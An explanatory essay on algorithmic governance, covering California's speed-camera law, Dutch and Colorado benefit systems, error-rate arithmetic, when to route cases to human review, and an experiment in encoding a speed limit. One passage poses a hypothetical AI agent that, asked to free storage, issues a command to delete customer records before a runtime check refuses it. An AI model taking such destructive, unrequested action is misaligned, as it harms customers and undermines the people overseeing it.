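# Algorithmic governance: enforcing rules by machine instead of by manual review

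## What it means for a machine to apply a rule

Algorithmic governance means setting and applying rules through software that evaluates cases and acts on the result. Examples include a speed camera that triggers a fine, a benefits system that stops a payment when a claimant's income passes a limit, and a cloud computing service that refuses to create a database without a password. Someone wrote each of these rules for a computer, which applies it to cases that perhaps nobody has looked at.

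In manual review, the older method, a person examines a case before or after the rule takes effect and can change the outcome. With automated enforcement, a machine detects a suspected violation and imposes the consequence without a person reviewing the case. Many real systems fall between the two, though people still call most of them "automated".

### Where the idea came from

The sociologist A. Aneesh, in *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002), called this kind of governance "algocracy", the rule of the algorithm. After interviewing programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India, Aneesh concluded that much of the control in companies had moved into software. Some scholars had taken the cuts to middle management at American companies at the time for the end of bureaucratic control. Code depends much less than bureaucracy on people accepting the authority of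 rules, and much less than surveillance on people knowing that someone may be watching. In Aneesh's example, a bank teller filling in a form on a screen cannot put an address where the phone number goes, so no manager has to give an order or punish a mistake. A later article by Aneesh, *Global Labor* (2009), used the idea to explain how Indian workers could do online projects for American corporations with no direct chain of command between them. It described code as a third way of organising work, alongside bureaucracy and the market.

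In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) trace the idea to the lawyer Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law", which treats software as a force on behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. They date the first worked-out use of the term "algorithmic governance" to 2013. That same year, the publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted "algorithmic regulation" as an efficient way to run things. The critic Evgeny Morozov soon objected that handing contested questions to technical systems removes those questions from politics. The term "government by algorithm" dates from the same period.

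The terms overlap but differ in meaning. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) reserves that phrase for systems that continually collect data from whatever they regulate and, where necessary, adjust their operation to reach a preset goal. A speed camera with a fixed threshold barely qualifies. Katzenbach and Ulbricht use a much broader definition that includes forms of social ordering nobody intended. The basic arrangement, in which software applies a rule to a case and triggers a consequence, falls between these definitions. Smuha (2026) notes in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* that governments now use algorithms in this way to interpret, implement and enforce their rules in fields from welfare benefits to asylum.

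Regulation *of* algorithms, a different subject with a confusingly similar name, concerns laws that bind software and its makers, such as the European Union's AI Act. A single statute can both authorize enforcement by machine and regulate the machines. California's speed-camera law allows cameras to enforce speed limits, and it also sets how often cities must calibrate the cameras and what the cameras may not photograph.

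### A speed limit in seven steps

That law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), allowed six cities to try speed cameras. It is an unusually useful example because it spells out nearly the whole chain: the written rule, its encoding, data collection, the evaluation, the action, the record and the appeal.

California's basic speed law, which is older than speed cameras, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road conditions. A traffic officer can apply it more or less as written. The officer can stop someone driving 30 mph in thick fog on a street with a 30 mph limit, and can let someone drive 42 mph on the same street when it is empty at dawn.

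A computer cannot readily apply a standard such as "reasonable", so encoding a rule means rewriting it with every threshold and exception fixed. The legislature set the cameras to trigger at 11 mph over the posted limit. The penalty is $50 up to 15 mph over, $100 from 16 to 25, and $200 from 26, with $500 for anyone who reaches 100 mph. Emergency vehicles pay nothing, and a first violation in the lowest band brings only a warning. Where a school zone has a lower limit for times when children are present, the camera may enforce it only during set periods around the start of school, lunch and the end of the day, whereas an officer would look to see whether any children were there. The encoded rule does not account for fog. Here, elected legislators chose the numbers and voted on them in public, which is better than leaving the choice to a programmer or a contractor.

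Next the system needs facts. A radar or laser unit measures the speed, a camera photographs the rear licence plate, and motor vehicle records supply the name of the registered owner. The city must inspect the equipment at least every 60 days, and an independent laboratory must calibrate each unit at least once a year. In Victoria, Australia, the government's fixed cameras measure each speeding car twice, with two independent units. An officer at the roadside can see who is driving and can ask why they were speeding. California's cameras cannot identify the driver, partly by design, since the law bans facial recognition and requires the photograph on the notice to exclude the rear window.

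Evaluation is the shortest step. The test is *v* − *L* ≥ 11, where *v* is the measured speed and *L* is the posted limit. On a 30 mph street, a car measured at 41 mph meets the test and a car at 40 does not. A computer does this in milliseconds to seconds, faster than a person could read the case. An officer with a radar gun does the same subtraction and then decides whether the driver is worth stopping. That second decision leaves room for mercy, common sense and prejudice. In its findings, the legislature cited racial bias in police traffic stops as one of its reasons for turning to cameras.

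The action is a notice of violation, which the city must issue to the registered owner within 15 days. It carries a civil penalty, with no points on the licence and no threat of suspension. The City of Oakland, in its *Detailed Explanation of Speed Tickets*, describes its cameras as sending tickets "automatically". Under the statute, however, a city employee issues the notice, and the city keeps the final decision on when to send one. In San Francisco, the camera vendor checks each citation and then agency staff review it, as a city official told ABC7 News in *How much revenue was made after 16K citations in 1 month*. Victoria requires two officers to agree that an offence occurred. On the strict definition, then, these programmes automate detection and keep manual review before the penalty. This review is not technically necessary, since radar linked to computers permits "almost complete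 automation" of checking and punishment, according to *The automated speed enforcement system in Great Britain*. How much the review adds depends on how carefully the employee checks, and the California statute leaves the screening of notices to each city's guidelines. Unlike a letter, an officer's traffic stop ends the speeding immediately. The law tries to make up for this by requiring systems that alert drivers in real time.

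A machine can also keep a record of every case it evaluates. In the speech *Information Law and Automated Governance*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2023) counts a good audit trail among the main benefits of automated decisions, because it lets people review them afterwards. An officer leaves a copy of each ticket and perhaps some notes, but no record of the drivers he let go. California's law deliberately limits the machine's records to protect drivers' privacy. The city must destroy a photograph within five business days if it leads to no notice, so nobody can check much later what the system or its reviewers passed over. The city may keep the evidence behind a notice for 60 days after the case closes, and a record of the fine alone for three years.

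The appeal is the last step. A driver stopped by an officer can dispute the violation on the spot, while a driver who receives a notice has 30 days to ask the issuing agency for a free review. The agency must cancel the notice if it finds that no violation occurred or that extenuating circumstances justify cancelling it. A driver who loses can ask for a hearing before an independent examiner, normally after paying the penalty, and can then take the case to court for $25. At the hearing, the notice counts as sufficient evidence unless the driver rebuts it, and the employee who issued it need not attend. The agency has up to 60 days to answer the first request, the hearing may come up to 90 days after the second, and the decision can take another 60, so the rules permit 210 days of waiting before the case reaches court.

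So in the Californian system, some of the discretion that the officer exercised at the roadside has moved to the legislators who picked the numbers. The rest is available only after the notice, and a driver has to ask for it.

### Two kinds of error, and two rules to measure them against

A false positive occurs when the system treats a permitted act as a violation or an innocent person as a violator. For example, the owner of a stolen car may receive a speeding notice after the thief speeds, even though the camera measured the speed and read the plate correctly. In California, the owner can correct this by returning a form within 30 days with a copy of the police report.

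A false negative is a violation that the system lets through. SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026) reported that improvements to San Francisco's speed cameras had enabled them to identify a greater share of speeding drivers, which implies that they had missed some during their first year. The cause can be as simple as a tree blocking a camera's view. The city planned maintenance to prevent this, as ABC7 News reported in *SF speed cameras now giving citations*.

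Both terms depend on which rule the evaluator measures against. When the camera ignored the driver doing 30 in the fog, it applied the encoded rule correctly, because the car was within the limit, but under the written law it missed a dangerous driver. When someone speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital, the notice is correct under the encoded rule, but a reviewer might well cancel it. A system can therefore follow its encoded rule perfectly and still depart from the law it is supposed to enforce, so evaluators need to specify which rule they used when they report an error rate.

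### Four distinctions

Blocking stops an act before it happens, and sanctioning penalises it afterwards. The bank teller's form blocks and the speed camera sanctions, but a device that physically held the car to 30 mph would block. The difference matters most when the machine is wrong. A driver with a good reason to speed can drive past the camera and contest the penalty later. If a device limits the car's speed, the driver can't speed at all, and there may be no record that there was anything to contest.

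Some systems advise a person and others decide alone. Katzenbach and Ulbricht found both on social media in 2019. Facebook's hate speech software flagged posts for human moderators to review. YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a database of copyrighted works, generally carried out its decisions without routine human involvement. The distinction can be unclear in practice. Katzenbach and Ulbricht point to predictive policing, where software recommends places to patrol and officers formally decide but may lack the capacity to overrule it, in which case its recommendations are in effect decisions.

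Rules can also be fixed or learned. A person chose the camera's 11 mph threshold, and anyone can redo the subtraction. Nobody can write a rule that short for hate speech, so developers gather posts that people have labelled hateful or acceptable, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The resulting classifier gives each new post a score. Someone still has to choose the threshold score at which the software acts, but no one wrote the rule that produces the score, and developers often cannot explain why one post scored higher than another.

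The last distinction is whether the rule must be obeyed by people or by software. People can anticipate a fine, misread a sign, plead hardship or appeal. Software does none of this unless someone builds it in, but its actions pass through other software, which can intercept them. This has become pressing with AI agents, software in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can write both prose and computer commands) chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage space and the agent issues a command to delete customer records. A check placed between the agent and the database can refuse the command. Engineers call this kind of checking, done while the agent works, runtime governance. They often keep the rules as testable files, a practice known as policy as code. The checks still affect people,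 including the customers whose records are at stake and the employee whose legitimate request is refused.

A camera decides in an instant, but the letter may take two weeks, which gives a city employee time to look at the photograph. An agent, however, may take its next action within seconds. If a person must approve every action, the agent can work only as fast as that person, which removes much of the reason for using it.

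### What changes when the reviewer goes

Removing manual review can affect five things, and improving one may worsen another. The first is accuracy, or whether the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds than the official it replaced, judged by the written rule as well as the encoded one. The second is delay, which should be measured for disputes as well as penalties, since a penalty can be instant and the dispute that follows can take 210 days. The third is discretion, including who now holds it and whether that person ever sees a case. The fourth is accountability, which requires someone to answer for a bad outcome. That is simple when an officer signed the ticket, but harder when a legislature set the threshold, a vendor built the camera and a city employee approved the notice. California does at least forbid cities to pay the camera supplier by the number of notices. The fifth is the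 chance of correction. A wrongly penalised person has to learn of the decision and reach someone with the power to reverse it, and an encoding mistake will recur in every similar case until somebody notices. Legal scholars and economists have made predictions about most of these, some well before there was much evidence to test them.

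## Arguments and arithmetic about rules that apply themselves

### Who chooses the rule

The slogan "code is law" began as a warning. Lessig (2000) argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that the internet's hardware and software already regulate its users, because they determine how easily someone can stay anonymous, publish or spy. Suppose a website admits only adults. It could accept a certificate that confirms a visitor's age and nothing else, or it could demand one that also gives their name, address and citizenship. Both designs enforce the same age limit, but only the first protects privacy, and programmers will choose it only if the market or the law gives them a reason to. If the government stays out, companies make the choice. Lessig wanted constitutional values to constrain code no matter who writes it.

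Post (2000), in *What Larry Doesn't Get*, accepted that code embodies values but denied that the public should therefore choose it collectively. He argued that people who disagree about values may do better if they can each choose among many competing designs. This is a good argument about websites, which users can leave, but a poor one about benefits offices and speed cameras, which have no competitors.

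Lessig had classed software with physical architecture, such as walls. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, agreed that software, like a wall, works automatically and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But programmers can make software do almost anything they can describe precisely, which makes it more like a statute. Grimmelmann expected software to apply rigid rules, often without showing people where the line between permitted and forbidden lies. People cannot ignore such a rule and can at best undo its effects later. Software can also fail suddenly, because hackers can alter it and no person is there to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

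Users of Ethereum, a shared digital ledger that runs self-executing contracts, took the slogan "code is law" literally and held that a contract's published code settled any dispute about it. Then an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called TheDAO. By the users' own principle, the flaw was part of the contract, but the community split the ledger to undo the damage. Crafa (2022) observes in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* that nobody really accepts a security error as part of what they signed when large sums are at stake.

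Government officials who dealt directly with the public used to have some say in the rules they applied. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this changed for Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of their applicants and set grants by judgement. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later the students typed in the data themselves.

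Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the system designers, who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review such interpretations, agencies to publish their decision trees, and hardship clauses that let a person depart from an unjust result.

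Later research complicated this account. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that front-line officials still used discretion to interpret cases and make choices, but their managers could no longer see them doing it. Ministers and senior managers also keep formal control, because engineers need their approval for each change. That control may be limited in practice, because the rules can be too hard to trace for a minister to supervise them. In the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, after years of additions to old software.

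### Rules that change in translation

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron makes a legal argument for the worry about designers. Under American administrative law, an agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and a hearing, and an agency that makes a general rule must usually let the public see it and comment. A programmer who encodes a rule wrongly makes a new general rule and applies it to individuals without either protection.

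Citron's main evidence was Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. It denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. It also gave food stamps to college students who did not work enough hours to qualify, and no legislator or agency head had chosen either result.

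Citron also identified a reason why existing procedures would miss these bugs. This responds to the objection that they were ordinary bugs, which call for better testing rather than new constitutional doctrine, and that caseworkers misread rules too. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Hiring an expert to examine a benefits program costs far more than one person's food stamps are worth, so a judge would probably refuse, even though the examination would help everyone whose case passes through the same code. Poor notices also discourage people from asking for a hearing, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right, a form of automation bias. Citron therefore proposed training hearing officers about this bias and requiring every system to record the facts and rules behind each decision.

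Testing cannot help where the law has no single meaning. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, examined the European Union's rules on rest for truck and bus drivers, which software enforces using data recorded in the vehicle. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday at 00:00 to Sunday at 24:00, but in places "week" has to mean any 168 consecutive hours. It also requires a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest to make up the time before the end of the third week afterwards, but does not specify when the make-up period begins, so read literally it would let a driver count extra rest taken three years earlier. A programmer has to decide what the law is on such points before the software can run.

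Jespersen and colleagues suggest writing laws of this kind with mathematical precision, or even making the program the official law. Legislators would then vote on the rule that the machine applies, which would address much of Citron's complaint if they could read it. Jespersen and colleagues limit the proposal to largely quantitative laws, such as those on driving hours, and note that criminal intent is harder to express in quantities.

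### Decisions that people cannot understand

Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* that a system could lack legitimate authority even if its programmers made no mistakes and it reached better decisions than officials do. He drew on the philosopher David Estlund, who had argued that knowing better than other people does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. Producing better results would likewise not be enough to give an algorithm that right. If people can neither take part in its decisions nor follow its reasoning, they have grounds to reject its authority, even when its decisions are correct. Publishing the code would not solve this, because a published system can still be too complicated to understand.

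Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only where it leads to further wrongs, such as breaches of duties and rights. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* considers how little voters and policymakers can be expected to know, and concludes that governments still have good reasons to use algorithms. Volkov's version is easier to apply, because a claimant who cannot find out why a payment stopped cannot contest it, and a court can recognise that wrong. Danaher's argument is strongest against rules that a program learned from data, and has little force against a speed camera, whose rule fits in one line.

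### Precise rules and open standards

The economist Louis Kaplow analysed the same choice by its costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He defined a rule as a law whose content is fixed before people act, such as a 50 mph limit, and a standard as a law whose content an official works out afterwards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Rules cost more to write because someone has to investigate the matter in advance, while standards cost more to apply because officials and the people they govern have to work out the answer each time. If a rule costs $500,000 to prepare and saves $50 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for common situations and standards for rare ones.

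Computers cut the cost of applying a rule to almost nothing, which makes rules an even more attractive choice. Citron feared that agencies would choose rules because they were cheap, regardless of the results. Citron cites a legal services worker who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate. Citron would automate decisions where consistency matters more than discretion, but would have people decide when the law says an official "may" do something or lets a person plead circumstances that software cannot anticipate.

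Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. A legislature would state a broad goal, such as safe and quick travel. Software would turn that goal into a microdirective, their term for a specific instruction to one person in one situation, and deliver it before the person acts. A driver might see a limit of 22 mph on the dashboard in fog and 41 mph on a clear morning. Such a law would give the clear notice of a rule and still fit the circumstances, as a standard does.

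A machine cannot balance safety against speed until someone has decided how many minutes of travel are worth one injury. Legislators often write "reasonable" because they disagree on such a number or would rather not announce it. Casey and Niblett's proposal would require them to choose one publicly or leave the choice to whoever builds the software. It would also replace a rule that drivers can check with a prediction that they cannot, so Danaher's objection applies here too.

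### What happens when every violation counts

Critics of automation often say that legislatures write laws expecting officials to enforce only some of them. If so, using a machine to catch everyone changes the law's effect even though its text stays the same.

Dutch speeding fines show what incomplete enforcement used to involve. Before 1990, according to Bovens and Zouridis, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver often only gave a reprimand. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor reconsidered the circumstances and could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could then consider them too. If the driver also ignored the judge's fine, usually not much happened. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographed the plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. Prosecutors lost the power to reduce a fine when a driver proved that a traffic sign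 was missing.

If a machine catches more offences and the fine stays the same, offenders pay more in total. Say the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in 100. Each offence then costs the driver $2 on average, so someone who speeds on 250 commutes a year can expect to pay about $500. With a camera that catches every offence, the same driver would pay $50,000. To keep the old average, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2.

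California's legislature acted as if it accepted this reasoning when it kept camera penalties mild and did not penalize drivers for slightly exceeding the speed limit. The claim is much less convincing for child benefit. The Dutch system receives birth records from the municipal register and prepares the parents' application. If more eligible families receive the money as a result, the law is working as written, although the budget may have been based on some never applying.

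Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He imagines a government program that searches every computer in the country for one stolen secret document, disturbs nothing, and reports back only if it finds the document. The US Constitution bans searches without suspicion, and its framers had in mind soldiers ransacking houses. They did not have to decide whether they objected to the ransacking or to the state searching people it had no reason to suspect, because in 1791 the state could not search people without disturbing them. Lessig calls this a latent ambiguity. A search that disturbs no one exposes the ambiguity, and the constitutional text does not resolve it.

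So the claim is right about penalties and prohibitions that were tolerable only because officials did not always apply them. That does not mean officials should keep applying them selectively. When the police can punish only some of the people who break a law, they choose which ones, and California's legislators turned to cameras partly because of racial bias in those choices. A legislature can instead lower the fine, raise the threshold or write the exceptions into the law. It has to make these choices deliberately, because when researchers asked programmers to encode the same speed limit, their versions produced very different numbers of tickets.

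### The official as the alternative

Much of this criticism compares software with an official who is patient, fair and able to explain every decision. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), object that no such official exists. People get tired, forget things and favour their first impressions, and groups have failings of their own. Nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain, and the reasons a caseworker gives may not be the real ones. Coglianese and Lai conclude that a government should use a machine for a particular task when it does that task better than people do.

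The critics' own sources support automation on several points. Before computerization, women students in the Netherlands received smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. The US agency that handles job discrimination complaints had a backlog of 6,133 charges in 1966 and 130,000 in 1977, according to figures Citron cites. Schmidt and Scott (2021) point out in *Regulatory discretion* that discretion also threatens equal treatment and moves decisions away from legislators. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it for the rest.

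None of this shows that a given system is better than the people it replaces. In Colorado, state auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications, and a fair test would compare that with the caseworkers' record before the system was introduced. The kind of error matters as well as the number. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that decided how much care disabled people needed. Calo and Citron (2021) recount in *The Automated Administrative State* that the algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", a mistake that even a tired nurse would probably not make.

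### Counting the errors

Coglianese and Lai's question calls for numbers, and a simple model shows which ones. Suppose that a system evaluates *N* cases and that a share *p* of them are violations. It wrongly acts against a share *f* of the innocent cases, the false-positive rate, and misses a share *m* of the violations, the false-negative rate. Then:

- wrongful actions = *N*(1 − *p*)*f*
- missed violations = *Npm*
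- correct actions = *Np*(1 − *m*)

A hypothetical benefits agency uses software to check 100,000 payments a month for fraud, and 500 of them (0.5%) are fraudulent. The software wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments and misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. It catches 450 frauds, misses 50 and penalises 995 honest claimants. Of the 1,445 people it acts against, 69% have done nothing wrong.

The vendor could still advertise the system as 99% accurate, because it is right about 98,955 payments out of 100,000. A 1% error rate among the many honest people produces more cases than a 90% detection rate among the few dishonest ones. If 20% of payments were fraudulent, the same software would catch 18,000 frauds and wrongly penalise 800 people, about 4% of those penalised. With these error rates, most penalties would be wrong whenever violations made up less than about 1.1% of cases. An agency therefore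 needs to know how common violations are, as well as the error rates, to estimate what share of its penalties will be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. An official who examined all 100,000 payments and wrongly accused 1% of the honest claimants would accuse 995 innocent people. Officials usually avoid this by looking only at cases that already seem suspicious, among which violations are more common. Unlike a machine, they also lack the time to examine everyone.

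To compare systems, an agency has to put a price on each kind of error and add the costs of waiting, review and appeals:

*C* = *aN*(1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *qs*) + *bNpm* + *kR* + *dT*

Here *a* is the harm of a wrongful action that stands, and *b* is the harm of a missed violation. Reviewers examine *R* cases, including appeals, at a cost of *k* each. People wait a total of *T* days, and each day does harm *d*. A share *q* of those wrongly penalised appeal, and a share *s* of these appeals succeed.

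Appeals can leave most wrong penalties in place. If 20% of the 995 wrongly penalised claimants appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency reverses 159 penalties and 836 stand. If the agency counted only reversed penalties as wrong, it would report an error rate of 11%, when the true figure is 69%. Worse notices would lower the reported rate, since fewer people would appeal.

Manual review makes everyone wait, while automated enforcement makes mainly the wrongly penalised wait. If each of the 159 successful claimants waited the 210 days that California's camera rules allow before a case reaches court, they would wait about 33,000 days in total. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law must apply to AI agents at the time of each act and at the speed at which they act, because courts respond slowly and only after the act. It proposes its own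 system for doing this. The point about speed is sound, but a faster decision lowers only *T*. It leaves *f* unchanged and may remove the time in which someone could have noticed a mistake.

The model also treats cases as separate, but an AI agent can do harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. Formal models of agent policies therefore evaluate an action together with the steps that led to it (the execution path).

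### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Many systems can attach a probability to each case instead of a bare yes or no. Let *x* be the probability that a case is a violation. Acting on the case costs (1 − *x*)*a* on average, because the person may be innocent. Letting it pass costs *xb*, because the person may be guilty. Having someone examine it costs *k*, assuming for the moment that the reviewer is always right. Review is the cheapest choice when

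*k*/*b* < *x* < 1 − *k*/*a*

Suppose that a wrongful penalty does $1,000 of harm, a missed fraud costs $400 and a review costs $40. The system should clear cases with a probability of fraud below 10%, penalise those above 96% and send the rest to a person. If reviewers become scarce and a review costs $200, the range sent for review shrinks to between 50% and 80%. If a review costs more than about $286, the range disappears and the machine should decide every case alone.

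In the fraud example, suppose that 305 of the 1,445 flagged payments have very high scores, and 300 of these are fraudulent. The other 1,140, of which 150 are fraudulent, go to reviewers, who uphold 10% of the mistaken flags and release 10% of the frauds. The table compares this arrangement with three others, leaving out appeals and delay.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Wrongful penalties | Frauds missed | Penalties that are wrongful | Total cost |
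|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 500 | none | $200,000 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 995 | 50 | 69% | $1,015,000 |
| People check every flag | 1,445 | about 100 | 95 | 20% | $195,300 |
| People check doubtful flags | 1,140 | 104 | 65 | 19% | $175,600 |

Sending the doubtful flags to people removes almost nine-tenths of the wrongful penalties, at the price of 15 more missed frauds. It also beats a check of every flag, because fallible reviewers release some obvious frauds. The invented prices matter a great deal, though. With these, the machine alone does about five times as much damage as no enforcement at all, and even the best arrangement only narrowly beats doing nothing. (If fraud went unpunished, more people would presumably commit it, which the table ignores.)

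These gains depend on the reviewers having enough time. At 15 minutes a case, 1,140 cases take 285 hours a month. Two reviewers with 120 hours each can examine 960, so the backlog grows by 180 cases a month and exceeds two months' work after a year. The agency can hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or tell them to work faster. If working faster leads them to uphold half of the mistaken flags, wrongful penalties rise from 104 to 500. If they approve whatever the machine proposes, the number returns to 995, and the agency has spent $45,600 on reviews that prevented none of them.

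Real agencies divide cases in rougher ways. In 2014, computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications. Officials handled the applications that the system had flagged as a fraud risk and those with an international element, such as a child born abroad, for which the system often lacked data. Computers also decide about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns the Dutch file each year, which leaves more than a million for officials. In Florida's benefits system, as Citron describes it, a worker and the software worked on the same case. The worker interviewed claimants by telephone to judge whether they faced a "hardship" that justified further payments, then entered the answer, and the software made the rest of the decision.

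### One rule, many copies of the same mistake

All of these schemes send a human reviewer the cases that the software flags as uncertain, so they don't catch errors in the cases it doesn't flag. A program with the wrong income limit, for example, could have decided a Colorado cancer patient's application without flagging it.

If many officials decide 10,000 similar cases with an average error rate of 1%, and each errs independently of the others, about 100 people will get a wrong decision. The standard deviation is about 10, so the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If one encoded rule decides all 10,000 cases, with a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, the average is still 100, but the number is either zero or 10,000. The standard deviation is then about 995.

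Most arrangements fall between these extremes. If each case has the same chance *e* of error and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of errors in *n* cases has a variance of

*ne*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Because *n* multiplies the correlation, even a small correlation matters in a large system. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

Some of the usual checks also don't catch correlated errors. Running the same program again gives the same answer, whereas a second official may notice what the first one missed. An appeal that corrects one person's result leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Mistakes can also spread between agencies. For example, the Dutch tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database that other agencies use to decide means-tested benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated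 welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes, repeated one bad assumption across hundreds of thousands of cases.

In principle, a shared mistake is easier to repair, because one correction fixes every future case, but that correction can be slow. In Colorado, newspapers reported in 2005 that the rule for cancer patients was wrong, and programmers took about two years to correct it. In the meantime, workers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and officials issued 5,943 pages of workarounds.

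Human errors are not fully independent either. Dutch officials shared the assumption about sewing as an informal rule, and it lowered women's grants as reliably as code would have. Citron argues that prejudice of this kind keeps harming the same group, whereas programming mistakes are more likely to help some people and hurt others. That may be true of accidental mistakes, but it doesn't help the people they hurt.

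The remedy is to check a random sample of all cases, including those the system rates as high-confidence. If a wrong rule affects 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer must compare each result with the written law, because comparing it with the encoded rule would not reveal the error.

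## Experiments in encoding rules and enforcing them without discretion

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A reviewer who checks a program's results against the written law has to know what the law requires, and people who encode the same law can disagree about that. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti measured this disagreement in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), now a chapter of the collection *Robot Law*. They gave 52 programmers the recorded speed of a car over an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The totals ranged from no tickets to one for every speed reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

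Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write their programs. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. They told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing on it. Some students, especially in the first group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

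All the students could write a program that checks whether a car's speed is above the limit, but they differed over what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket, so traffic law has rarely had to define where one offence ends and the next begins. The car's computer produced a continuous stream of readings, so the students had to decide whether each reading above the limit was an offence, whether a run of them was a single offence, and whether a long run was worse than a short one. They also had to choose how far over the limit a driver could go before it counted. Police usually allow 5 to 10 mph, and in the experiment the car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit.

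A hypothetical drive shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the computer records the speed once a second, and the car is above the limit for 600 seconds, spread over eight stretches of road. It goes more than 5 mph over the limit on two of those stretches and never more than 10 mph over. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues 600 tickets. One that tickets each stretch issues eight, or two with a 5 mph tolerance and none with a 10 mph tolerance. At $50 a ticket, the driver would owe $30,000, $400, $100 or nothing.

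The students had no legal training, and nobody had to pay the tickets or answer a driver's complaint. A real agency would probably soon notice and fix a program that sent one commuter 600 tickets, but it might never notice one that issued five tickets where another would have issued three, since both numbers look reasonable. Officers also disagree with one another, and the experiment had no group of officers for comparison, so it cannot show that programmers vary more than police do.

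Two years later, the same four researchers argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that a government that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should deliberately keep some inefficiency and human judgement in the others. A red-light system that photographs a car, looks up its owner and prints the ticket leaves no room for either. California's speed-camera law leaves some, because a city employee issues each notice. Hartzog and colleagues prefer keeping some inefficiency to setting rules for leniency in advance. The drawback is that enforcement stays selective, which a written tolerance would avoid by treating every driver alike.

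### A lawyer beside the programmer

The third group's specification suggests that lawyers should be involved before the programming starts. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, also involves them in the programming itself. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each article directly beneath its text, so that the lawyer can check that the two match.

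Statutes tend to state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, the programmer has to combine them into one chain of conditions, and a condition in the wrong place can disable an exception. In Catala, the programmer writes the general rule and each exception separately and marks which overrides which. For California's speed cameras, the table of fines would be the general rule, and the exemption for emergency vehicles would be an exception attached to it. If two exceptions conflict and nobody has specified which prevails, the program stops with an error instead of silently applying one.

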